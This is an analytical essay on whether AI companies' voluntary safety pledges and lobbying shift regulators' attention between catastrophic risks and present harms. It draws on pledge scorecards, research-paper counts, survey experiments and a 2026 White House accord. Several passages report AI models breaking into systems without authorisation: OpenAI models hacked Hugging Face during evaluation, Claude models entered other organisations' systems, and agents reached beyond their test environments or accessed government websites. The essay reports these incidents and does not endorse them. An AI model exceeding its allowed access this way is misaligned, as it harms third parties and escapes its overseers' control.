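Anthropic scored 1 because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme. OpenAI scored 0 because the researchers found no evidence of one. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but scored 0 because it gave no evidence of doing so. Nvidia and Salesforce offered such detection to customers but scored 0 because neither had clearly said it used the same methods to protect its own AI systems. Anthropic was the only company to score 1 apart from Palantir, which got the point by default. The point made up a third of Anthropic's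 score for protecting model weights and a thirtieth of its total.

Anthropic's 1 shows only that the company published a policy mentioning its programme, not that the programme works. OpenAI got a 0, but a company gets that score whether it has no programme or keeps one secret. Companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not to reveal how they watch their own staff, and they have good reason to keep this from potential thieves.

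The published reasons for some scores are also uneven. Microsoft lost a point because its testing framework did not cover models that copy themselves, one of the dangers on the White House's list. Anthropic got that point, although the published reason mentions only national security, weapons, and trust and safety. Anthropic had published tests of whether its models could copy themselves, so its score may well be right, but those tests appear only under a different indicator.

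### The lowest score concerns stolen models

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9%, which includes Palantir's three free points.) Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's supervision and try to remove its safeguards, so this promise is closely tied to catastrophic risks.

The table shows how many companies got credit for some of the promises. It leaves Palantir out of the last three rows.

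| Promise | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Protect children | 11 of 16 |
| Advance privacy | 10 of 16 |
| Report on risks to society, such as bias | 7 of 16 |
| Report tests for severe dangers | 5 of 16 |
| Keep model weights in a secure environment | 4 of 15 |
| Limit which staff can reach the weights | 3 of 15 |
| Detect insider threats | 1 of 15 |

These results don't fit the view that AI companies take care of catastrophic risks and neglect everything else. The leading developers show the same pattern. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum got the point for protecting children and five got it for privacy, but the group averaged only 44% on protecting model weights.

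A more cynical version of the accusation is that companies talk about catastrophe and do little about any risk. The higher scores on children and privacy also seem to count against this version, but those promises were vaguer and much easier to keep. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other actions undermined them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

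Some of the zeros on weights are also weak evidence of a company's priorities. Some signatories mostly do not develop models, and Meta releases the weights of its Llama models to the public. Weights are also among a developer's most valuable property, so even a company unconcerned about catastrophe would want to guard them. Secrecy probably explains some of the zeros too, but at least one company met each of the three indicators, so companies can publish something about security without disclosing everything.

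### Promises to publish, and later revisions

A missing document is more informative under the Seoul commitments of 2024. A signatory that never publishes the framework it promised has broken the pledge, and it cannot use secrecy as an excuse. In 2025 SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies, including Nvidia and Magic, which were not among the first 16 signatories. At least six of those 16 were therefore not graded, and an investigator should look for a framework from each of them before concluding that they kept the pledge.

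The easiest thing to check is whether a company published its framework. An investigator can also check whether the framework contains the required risk thresholds, and whether the company did what it promised when a model reached one. Discretionary wording makes this last check almost impossible, because a company that says it "may consider" pausing has kept its word whether or not it pauses.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it replaced its 2025 policy in February 2026. An investigator can check whether a revision loosened or tightened a company's duties by comparing the two versions clause by clause and grading each clause on the three-point scale for obligation strength. Suppose the old version says that the company will have outsiders test any model above a threshold before releasing it, and the new one says that it may seek outside advice. The clause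 falls from 3 to 1, even if the new document is longer and covers more risks.

The timing of a revision can help explain it. If a company loosens a threshold just before releasing a model that would have crossed it, that looks like DuPont's choice of a lenient cutoff after seeing the blood tests. If the old test had kept raising false alarms for a year, the change may be sensible. Now that California's SB 53 makes frameworks binding, a company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less, even if it is just as worried about the danger as before.

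### What corporate researchers study

Research papers are another way to see what companies work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. With help from a language model, they identified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for keywords about high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. They split credit for a paper among its authors' institutions.

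They found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on work before a model's release, especially alignment and testing. Companies paid less attention over time to problems that arise after release, such as bias, and by the end of the period only the universities were paying attention to ethics and bias. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with a group of high-stakes subjects that included persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, copyright violations and false statements by chatbots.

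This seems to support the accusation that companies neglect present harms, but the figure for the universities was only 6%. Academics don't sell chatbots, so commercial interest can't be the main reason they neglect these harms. One likely reason is that they can't see how people use the products. Companies hold the conversation logs and incident reports, and Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to such data. Lack of access can't explain why the companies published slightly less on these subjects than the universities did.

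The companies did not neglect safety research as a whole. It made up between 15% and 18% of their papers, compared with 12% to 13% for the universities. (The ranges reflect some uncertainty about whether the published totals already include the safety papers.)

The work on alignment and testing also includes research that is not about catastrophic risks. Strauss and colleagues count fine-tuning and training on human feedback as alignment, and companies use these methods to make chatbots more helpful as well as safer. Their findings therefore show that companies prefer to study models in the laboratory rather than in use, but not whether companies favour catastrophic risks over present harms. To test that, someone would have to sort the same papers by risk, using the categories applied to the pledges.

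Papers are also an imperfect measure of effort. They don't show how much a company spent, and Strauss and colleagues note that companies increasingly keep their findings to themselves. The researchers left out system cards, the reports companies publish with new models, which include some of the testing for bias. A company may also have studied how its chatbot affects vulnerable users and decided not to publish the results, perhaps because a plaintiff could use them in court.

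Companies' publications can still influence which risks regulators hear about. After adjusting for shared authorship, the five companies had fewer than half as many papers on generative AI as the universities, but about 120,000 citations compared with the universities' 79,000. An official who reads the most cited research will therefore tend to read about the problems that companies chose to study. This could draw officials' attention to those problems even if nobody at the companies intended it.

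### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had, without a person directing them, broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, reported that the break-in happened while OpenAI was evaluating the models, one of which it had not released. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

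OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer did not intend, to solve hard tasks. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models and says a research model available only inside the company was mainly responsible.

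A checklist of promises would probably have missed this danger. OpenAI received full marks for testing in the scores for 2024, and it was testing its models when the incident happened. The 2023 commitments call for outside experts to help test major public releases, but the model mainly responsible for the incident was not public. A company can keep its promise to test for dangers and still cause harm through the way it runs the tests.

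The incident would be stronger evidence about OpenAI's priorities if the company had known about the danger and done little to prevent it. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that people already expected frontier models to be capable of such an attack because of expert assessments and tests of hacking ability. That makes it hard to call the attack unforeseeable. But OpenAI could have known that a model could break into another company's systems without knowing that a particular test was badly contained. To show that OpenAI ignored a warning, an investigator would need a dated message about its safeguards, evidence that someone with authority read it, and a record of what that person did next.

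OpenAI deserves some credit for openness in its later account, because admitting that its models had behaved in ways it did not intend is more embarrassing than admitting to a security lapse. However, Hugging Face had published its own technical report on the intrusion, so OpenAI could not have kept the intrusion secret.

The incident also makes it harder to dismiss warnings about AI and hacking as a distraction from real problems. It fell far short of a catastrophe, but a model attacked another company without anyone asking it to. Anyone coding pledges written after July 2026 will need a rule for whether hacking by AI systems counts as a catastrophic risk, a present harm or both.

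### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also called for an industry slowdown and for laws to regulate the most capable models. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It moved the start from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the protection of its model weights.

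The delay is a good test of whether a company will act to its own disadvantage, because Anthropic seems to have had a choice. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular security incident or concern prompted the decision. The delay is also consistent with Amodei's essay from two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A call for everyone to slow down might help a leading company stay ahead, but a delay that binds only Anthropic gives its competitors time to catch up.

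The announcement also suggests that the industry's low scores for protecting weights were not entirely due to secrecy. Anthropic had one of the three highest scores on that promise at the end of 2024, and two years later it decided that its security was not good enough for its next model. The threat had probably grown, though, as models became more valuable to steal.

It is much less clear how far the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic continued its other research, and researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, so they make up much of the lost time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too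 low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate of two to three days measures how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A company could lose a lot of money on a precaution that achieves almost nothing. The estimate also leaves out the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the public could benefit even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. But the estimate makes it less plausible that Anthropic gave up much of its competitive position, and a smaller sacrifice is weaker evidence that the company was sincere.

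Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps it up. If the wait applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

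Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He may be right that it would do little to prevent a disaster. That does not make Amodei insincere, because Amodei believes that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable and that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Someone who sincerely thinks a competitor would be more reckless may keep going at nearly full speed. But this belief is compatible with almost any pace, so critics will struggle to refute it by pointing to how fast Anthropic works.

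Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that the delay was a real change of plan. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Investors could also sue over a misleading statement, since Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier. These are decent reasons to think the delay happened but weaker reasons to think safety was the only motive, and Amodei himself said only that it was the primary one.

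Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, had raised a similar objection to earlier temporary slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify, instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

As an invented example, suppose a company in Anthropic's position would announce such a delay 30% of the time if it were sincerely worried, and 15% of the time if it were mainly interested in its image. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who began with even odds should now put the chance that the company is sincere at 67%. The ratio would be higher if Anthropic had let an outside auditor confirm the original schedule, or if it had clearly lost customers because of the delay.

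Anthropic's conduct in January 2027 should provide better evidence. If its security and alignment still fall short of the standard it set, waiting longer would suggest that it meant what it said, because a company that only wanted a favourable headline would have little reason to wait. An investigator would need to find out what the standard was, who decided whether the company had met it, and whether that decision came before training began.

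## Check whether regulators' attention moved

A company's pledges, lobbying and later conduct may all suggest that it tried to steer regulators, but it succeeded only if officials worked on different problems than they would otherwise have chosen. Critics worry most about crowding-out, in which attention to one risk falls because attention to another has risen.

Attention also means different things for the public and for institutions. Public attention to a risk means that people worry about it, read about it or search for it online. Institutional attention means that legislators and agencies hold hearings on it, assign it staff and money, and write laws about it. Most of the evidence concerns public attention because it is much easier to measure, but voters can worry about a problem for years before any committee takes it up.

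### Experiments with alarming headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another group read about its immediate risks, a third group read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

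Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The alarming headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

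| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

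Six of the seven changes are increases, although only one is statistically significant. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which fits the distraction theory and has a p-value just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The third experiment covered impact again, with a larger sample, and found no fall. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a true effect as large as −0.42 looks unlikely, at least among Americans.

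This is good evidence against the idea that reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a long campaign, because participants read five short items once and answered straight away. They also rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which come closer to forcing a choice, but in their article they used the ratings to test the distraction theory.

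The experiments also cannot show what happened to committee time, agency budgets, staff or the content of laws. Hoes was cautious about the result in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Such discussion could still reduce a particular agency's attention to present problems.

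### The distraction argument outside the laboratory

Swoboda and colleagues looked for the distraction argument's supposed effects in politics and business. They accept that technology executives are prominent in debates about AI policy, but think the executives' existing power and resources explain this better than talk of extinction does. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, although they usually played down the risks.

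They found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion toward the future. In February 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. That July, the Washington Post reported a complaint by whistleblowers that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted regulators to panic about its technology would have little reason to block such warnings, though it might still want to control which ones regulators heard.

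Policymakers also continued to address present harms. In October 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses.

These examples refute the claim that everyone stopped caring about present harms, but they are weaker evidence against the narrower accusation that some attention was diverted from those harms. Pichai was responding to a scandal that was already public, so his response is little evidence of what Google raises with regulators in private. An executive order can cover fraud and still give it less space than it would have had otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible, because different risks may call for different remedies. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their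 training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve little.

The evidence on trends in attention comes from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and whose work is closer to existential risk than to current harms. In spring 2023, an open letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction put existential risk from AI in the news. Grunewald found that Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose afterwards, and that prominent critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before. Foundations also kept funding these critics' organisations. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021.

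Copyright, which the companies had left out of their White House commitments that summer, was a possible exception. In Grunewald's statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright. But searches about copyright rose overall after the spring, and Grunewald calls the model weak evidence because it probably omits other influences on both kinds of search. The data also stop in late 2023, before the Seoul summit and the fight over SB 1047.

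### A committee has fewer hours than worries

Critics can accept all of this and still argue that companies have distracted institutions. A survey respondent can rate two risks nine out of ten, but if a committee can hold only six hearings, each one it spends on one risk is unavailable for the other. An agency that spends its hiring budget on biologists has less left to hire people who can audit recruitment software. A bill that applies only to models above a computing-power threshold would not cover a small model that unfairly rejects job applicants.

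On this account, companies can shift regulators' attention without changing anyone's opinion. An official may care about discrimination as much as ever and still spend the month on biological weapons, because that is what the meetings, consultations and draft standards are about. The early choices may also last, because an agency that hires specialists in dangerous capabilities will get reports on that subject, which then help set its priorities for the following year. Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, before money and habit fix their choices in place.

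Institutions have spent time and money on catastrophic risks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one of the main arguments for existential risk, mentions the UK's 2023 summit, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, and the California legislature's passage of SB 1047. To call this crowding-out, a critic would need to show that some of that time and money would otherwise have gone to present harms. The institute's donors might otherwise have given to causes unrelated to AI.

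The six Senate hearings that Leach studied are limited evidence of how the subcommittee that heard Altman's warnings spent its time. Two dealt with present concerns, the future of journalism and deepfakes in elections. The other four had general titles such as "Principles for Regulation", which do not show how senators used the time. An investigator could find out by coding the roughly 15 hours of testimony by the risk discussed.

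The institutional argument is most convincing over a few months, when a committee's calendar and an agency's budget are largely fixed. Over several years, legislators can add hearings and hire staff, and alarm about AI may prompt them to do so. Officials can also resist distraction. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

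### What 18 state committees wrote about

The best evidence on institutions comes from committees that American states have set up to study AI and recommend policies. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had such committees and that 18 of these had published reports. They recorded which risks each report mentioned, then compared the results with 65 documents in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The table shows some of the risks.

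| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | 44% |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
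| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% |

(The paper elsewhere gives 13% for weapons and cyberattacks, but no whole number of reports out of 18 produces that figure. The 16% in the table corresponds to three reports.)

If companies had persuaded the committees to worry about catastrophe instead of present harms, we would expect roughly the opposite pattern. The companies had access to the committees. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed the committee came from industry and only three represented civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google. Either the companies did not press catastrophic risks on these committees, or the committees were not persuaded.

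The results fit better with the accusation that companies stress innovation so that governments neglect risks of every kind. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas. In government services, benefits scored 30 points out of 36, compared with 21 for risks. In agriculture, no report mentioned any risk. But 11 of the committees listed economic growth as an aim, and 10 wanted to improve government operations, so they had reason to emphasise benefits whatever industry told them.

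The low figure for concentration of power may be more revealing, since large AI companies have an obvious interest in keeping attention away from it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three kinds of risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The top two were weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8%, and concentration of power, chosen by 23.5%. Each was mentioned in only three state reports. A company might be glad that the committees overlooked concentration of power, but if it was using weapons as a distraction, it could hardly have planned for them to overlook weapons too.

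The comparison has several weaknesses. The repository's documents were written to classify risks, while some of the state reports are only five pages long and had other purposes. A passing mention counted as much as a whole chapter. States may also leave weapons to the federal government, and legislators may not follow their committees. California's legislature passed SB 1047 the year after the state's 2023 report. Most importantly, the study does not track any committee over time, so its figures show where attention was but not whether anyone had moved it. Vermont's report dates from 2020, before any of the pledges, and at least nine others date from 2024.

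### A citation is not a change in the rule

Federal agencies leave better records because they publish proposed rules, collect comments and explain the final rules. An investigator can use these records to count how often an agency cites a company's comments, but that count may not be a good measure of the company's influence.

Love's 2026 study *Hearing, Not Heeding* suggests that this would greatly exaggerate the company's influence. According to Tran and colleagues, Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of the cases where agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially comments from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies acknowledging comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy. A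 large company's lawyers may therefore get its comments cited many times without getting any rule changed.

An older study, *When Will They Listen?*, found somewhat more responsiveness in rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised, but they agreed to more than half of the requests that only sought clearer wording and to substantive requests much less often.

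Even when the text does change, the comment may not be the reason. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) matched about 70,000 comments to individual obligations in rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. That gap may not reflect influence, because the comparison mixes controversial rules with obscure ones. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for those that drew more comments, but the 95% confidence interval, from 0.83 to 2.87, is consistent with either considerable influence or none.

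Most of the revised obligations had drawn no comments at all, so the agency must often have had other reasons for revising them. It also revised obligations at similar rates whether a supporter (68.3%) or an opponent (62.3%) had commented on them. These rules dealt with pollution, not AI, and the researchers deliberately included some that had attracted unusual attention. But it is just as easy to wrongly credit comments for changes to AI rules, because companies will probably comment most on rules that officials were already likely to rewrite.

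By the time an agency takes comments on a proposed rule, it has already chosen the subject. An investigator who wants to know whether companies steered that choice should look at earlier requests for information, work plans and private meetings.

### Pledges and the demand for law

There is stronger evidence that voluntary promises can reduce support for a law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments that told American voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. Their 2017 draft reported the effect only when nearly all companies took part.

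Malhotra told Stanford GSB (2019) how this might work. Companies try to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving the problem themselves, so onerous regulation is unnecessary. Maxwell and colleagues modelled this way of forestalling regulation, and the experiments suggest that it can work on officials as well as voters. It also implies that broad pledges such as the 2023 White House commitments deserve more suspicion as attempts to forestall regulation than pledges that leading companies refuse to sign. Meta's absence from the EU code, for instance, would have made it harder to argue that the industry was solving the problem itself.

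The experiments measured what people said they wanted, but an official's vote also depends on parties, donors and colleagues. They concerned pollution, which officials have regulated for decades. They tested whether pledges weaken support for a remedy, not whether pledges move attention from one risk to another.

A similar experiment could test the second question for AI. Researchers could randomly assign legislative staff to read a pledge about catastrophic risks, a pledge about present harms or nothing, then ask them to divide 20 hours of hearings among a list of risks. The fixed total would prevent staff from rating everything as important. If the control group gave discrimination four hours and the group that read about catastrophe gave it three, that would be direct evidence of crowding-out among people who help to plan hearings. However, staff give up nothing real when they allocate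 hypothetical hours, and a page of text is a much weaker influence than a year of lobbying.

### Compare trends with a place the companies left alone

An investigator can study real hearings by comparing how they changed after a pledge in one legislature with how they changed in another that the companies mostly ignored. Suppose companies briefed legislators in country A and then signed a pledge about catastrophic risks, but did little in country B. The table gives invented figures for the year before the briefings and the year after the pledge.

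| | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of hearings on AI | 50 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Hours on present harms | 30 | 40 | 22 | 30 |
| Share on present harms | 60% | 40% | 55% | 50% |

The share of time spent on present harms fell by 20 percentage points in A and by 5 in B. The gap between the two changes, which economists call a difference-in-differences, is 15 points. That looks like serious crowding-out.

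But legislators in A spent 10 more hours on present harms than before, and those in B spent 8 more, so by this measure present harms gained slightly more attention where the companies lobbied. In percentage terms, the hours rose by 33% in A and 36% in B. At B's rate, A would have reached about 41 hours instead of 40. The same records can therefore show a large loss, a small gain or almost no change, depending on the measure.

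The investigator should choose the measure before collecting the data. Hours are the better measure if the complaint is that present harms get too little scrutiny, while shares are better if total hours were fixed, which they clearly were not in A.

The calculation also assumes that attention in A would have followed the same trend as in B without the companies. There are several ways this could be wrong:

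- **Earlier trends:** attention to present harms may already have been falling faster in A. Several years of earlier data would help to show this.
- **Other events:** a serious cyberattack in A might explain the new hearings.
- **Spillover:** legislators in B can read the pledge too. If it influenced them, the comparison would understate its effect.
- **Reverse causation:** leaders in A may have invited the companies because they had already decided to focus on catastrophe.

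Several comparison countries are better than one, because any single country can easily be unusual. Suppose the investigator finds nine, and country A shows the largest fall of the ten. If the companies had no effect and each country was equally likely to show the largest fall, this would still happen one time in ten, so it would be useful evidence but far from proof.

### Match the wording, then check the meaning

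Wording can show more directly whether officials used what a company sent them. The investigator needs the company's submission, government drafts from before and after it, and the final text. If an unusual phrase appears in the submission and the later draft but not in the earlier one, the drafters may well have taken it from the company. But the company and the drafters may both have copied the phrase from an existing technical standard, so the investigator should search older documents and other groups' submissions for it.

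Software can help with long texts. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) presents DocuToads, a program that measures the smallest number of edits needed to turn one text into another. The researchers tested it on 20 EU laws by comparing the Council's version, the European Parliament's version and the final text, and checked its results against hand counts of the amendments. DocuToads did much better than an earlier program, Wordfish, which correctly identified the institution closer to the final text in nine of the 20 cases, about what chance would produce.

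Counting edits can still miss how much the meaning changed. If "developers shall test models before release" in a draft becomes "developers should test models before release" in the final text, a one-word edit has turned a duty into a suggestion. Fan and Yao found that their measure of text similarity could not reliably separate editorial changes from substantive ones, and they had to correct its results by hand.

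A person should therefore read the changes the software finds. *Policy Influence*, a study of campaigns to influence agencies, uses software to identify coalitions of lobbyists, then has people judge whether each coalition got the outcome it wanted. A similar study of AI should include coalitions that campaign against present harms. If they got what they asked for as often as the companies did, the companies' success would look less suspicious.

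Matching wording is much better at tracing what officials added than what they ignored. If a company persuades an agency never to consider job losses, that omission leaves no wording to match. But if an early draft mentioned job losses, the investigator can at least find out when the mention was deleted.

### Put the meetings in order

Dated meeting records can then show whether the company had a chance to cause the change. Suppose an agency's January work plan prioritizes discrimination in hiring. Its officials meet an AI company in March, and a revised plan in June prioritizes biological weapons instead. This sequence is consistent with steering. The evidence would be much stronger if the minutes showed that the company had asked for the change and an internal email gave that request as the reason.

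If an email from February showed that officials were already rewriting the plan, the company could hardly have started the change, though it might have encouraged it. The investigator should also list the agency's meetings with everyone else. A company may seem to have caused a change only because nobody checked whether officials had met university biologists or the defence ministry in the same month.

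US lobbying reports cover a whole quarter, so they are too vague to show when a company first contacted an agency, and official lists of meetings would miss an informal phone call. The most valuable document is often the agency's plan from before that first contact. US agencies can refuse to release drafts that reveal their internal deliberations, so an investigator may have to rely on published work plans, budget requests and hearing schedules.

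## A worked case: the White House joint commitment of September 2026

Six companies and President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House accord, on 29 September 2026. It is a good document for trying the whole procedure because it is only a page long and several signatories had recently published what they wanted from government. There is also a strong rival explanation to agenda-steering by the companies, which is that Trump himself did not want a law.

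### What the companies promised

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports most of the text. The companies promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
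2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and said they would take the steps whether or not a law required them.

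On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. An investigator who took the term literally would wrongly code the accord as being about machines far more intelligent than people.

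News reports also differ on how firmly the companies bound themselves. According to webindia123, each company must put the four layers in place, while Mascellino writes only that companies "should". The signatories' closing sentence says they are "committed to doing this", which makes the four layers promises rather than advice. But the companies set no deadline and did not promise to publish anything, so none of the promises clearly qualifies for the top grade on the three-point scale for obligation strength.

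| Promise | Risk | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity | Cyberattacks | 2 |
| Monitor models for biological and chemical threats | Weapons | 2 |
| Monitor alignment | Loss of control | 2 |
| Keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Loss of control, or a present harm | 2 |
| Check the controls internally and fix problems | None in particular | 2 |
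| Have an outsider assess the controls | None in particular | 2 |
| Give a board committee oversight | None in particular | 2 |
| Meet regularly to write standards | None in particular | 2 |

A second coder might give the board committee a 3, because companies with public shareholders usually disclose their board committees. The same coder might give the meetings a 1, because "regularly" could mean any frequency.

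### What the accord covers and leaves out

Only four of the promises name a risk, so one coding decision can change the result. If unintended hacking counts as a catastrophic risk, all four risks are catastrophic. The two invented baselines used earlier to explain the coverage ratio gave such risks 40% and 75%, so the ratio would be 2.5 or 1.3. But AI models had already broken into real companies' systems by September 2026, and a coder could reasonably call that a present harm. The catastrophic share would then fall to 75% and the ratios to 1.9 and 1.0, which would remove the tilt under the 75% baseline.

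The omissions are much clearer. The accord does not mention discrimination, privacy, fraud, job losses, copyright or harm to children. Five of the six signatories, all except xAI, had promised in 2023 to test their models for bias, so they had certainly considered it. The phrase "areas like" leaves the list of risks open, but a company could hardly break the accord by ignoring a risk that is not on the list.

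The list of remedies is narrow too. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, complains that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. Görgen's claim that the accord hands audits over to the companies' own boards is a little unfair, since the accord requires an independent outsider. A bigger weakness is that the outsider checks whether the controls operate "as intended", so a company with feeble controls that work as designed could pass.

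The most ordinary explanation for the choice of risks is that they were in the news. Mascellino lists recent disclosures from three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Days before the signing, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Almost anyone drafting an AI safety document that week, in industry or government, would have put hacking near the top of the list of risks.

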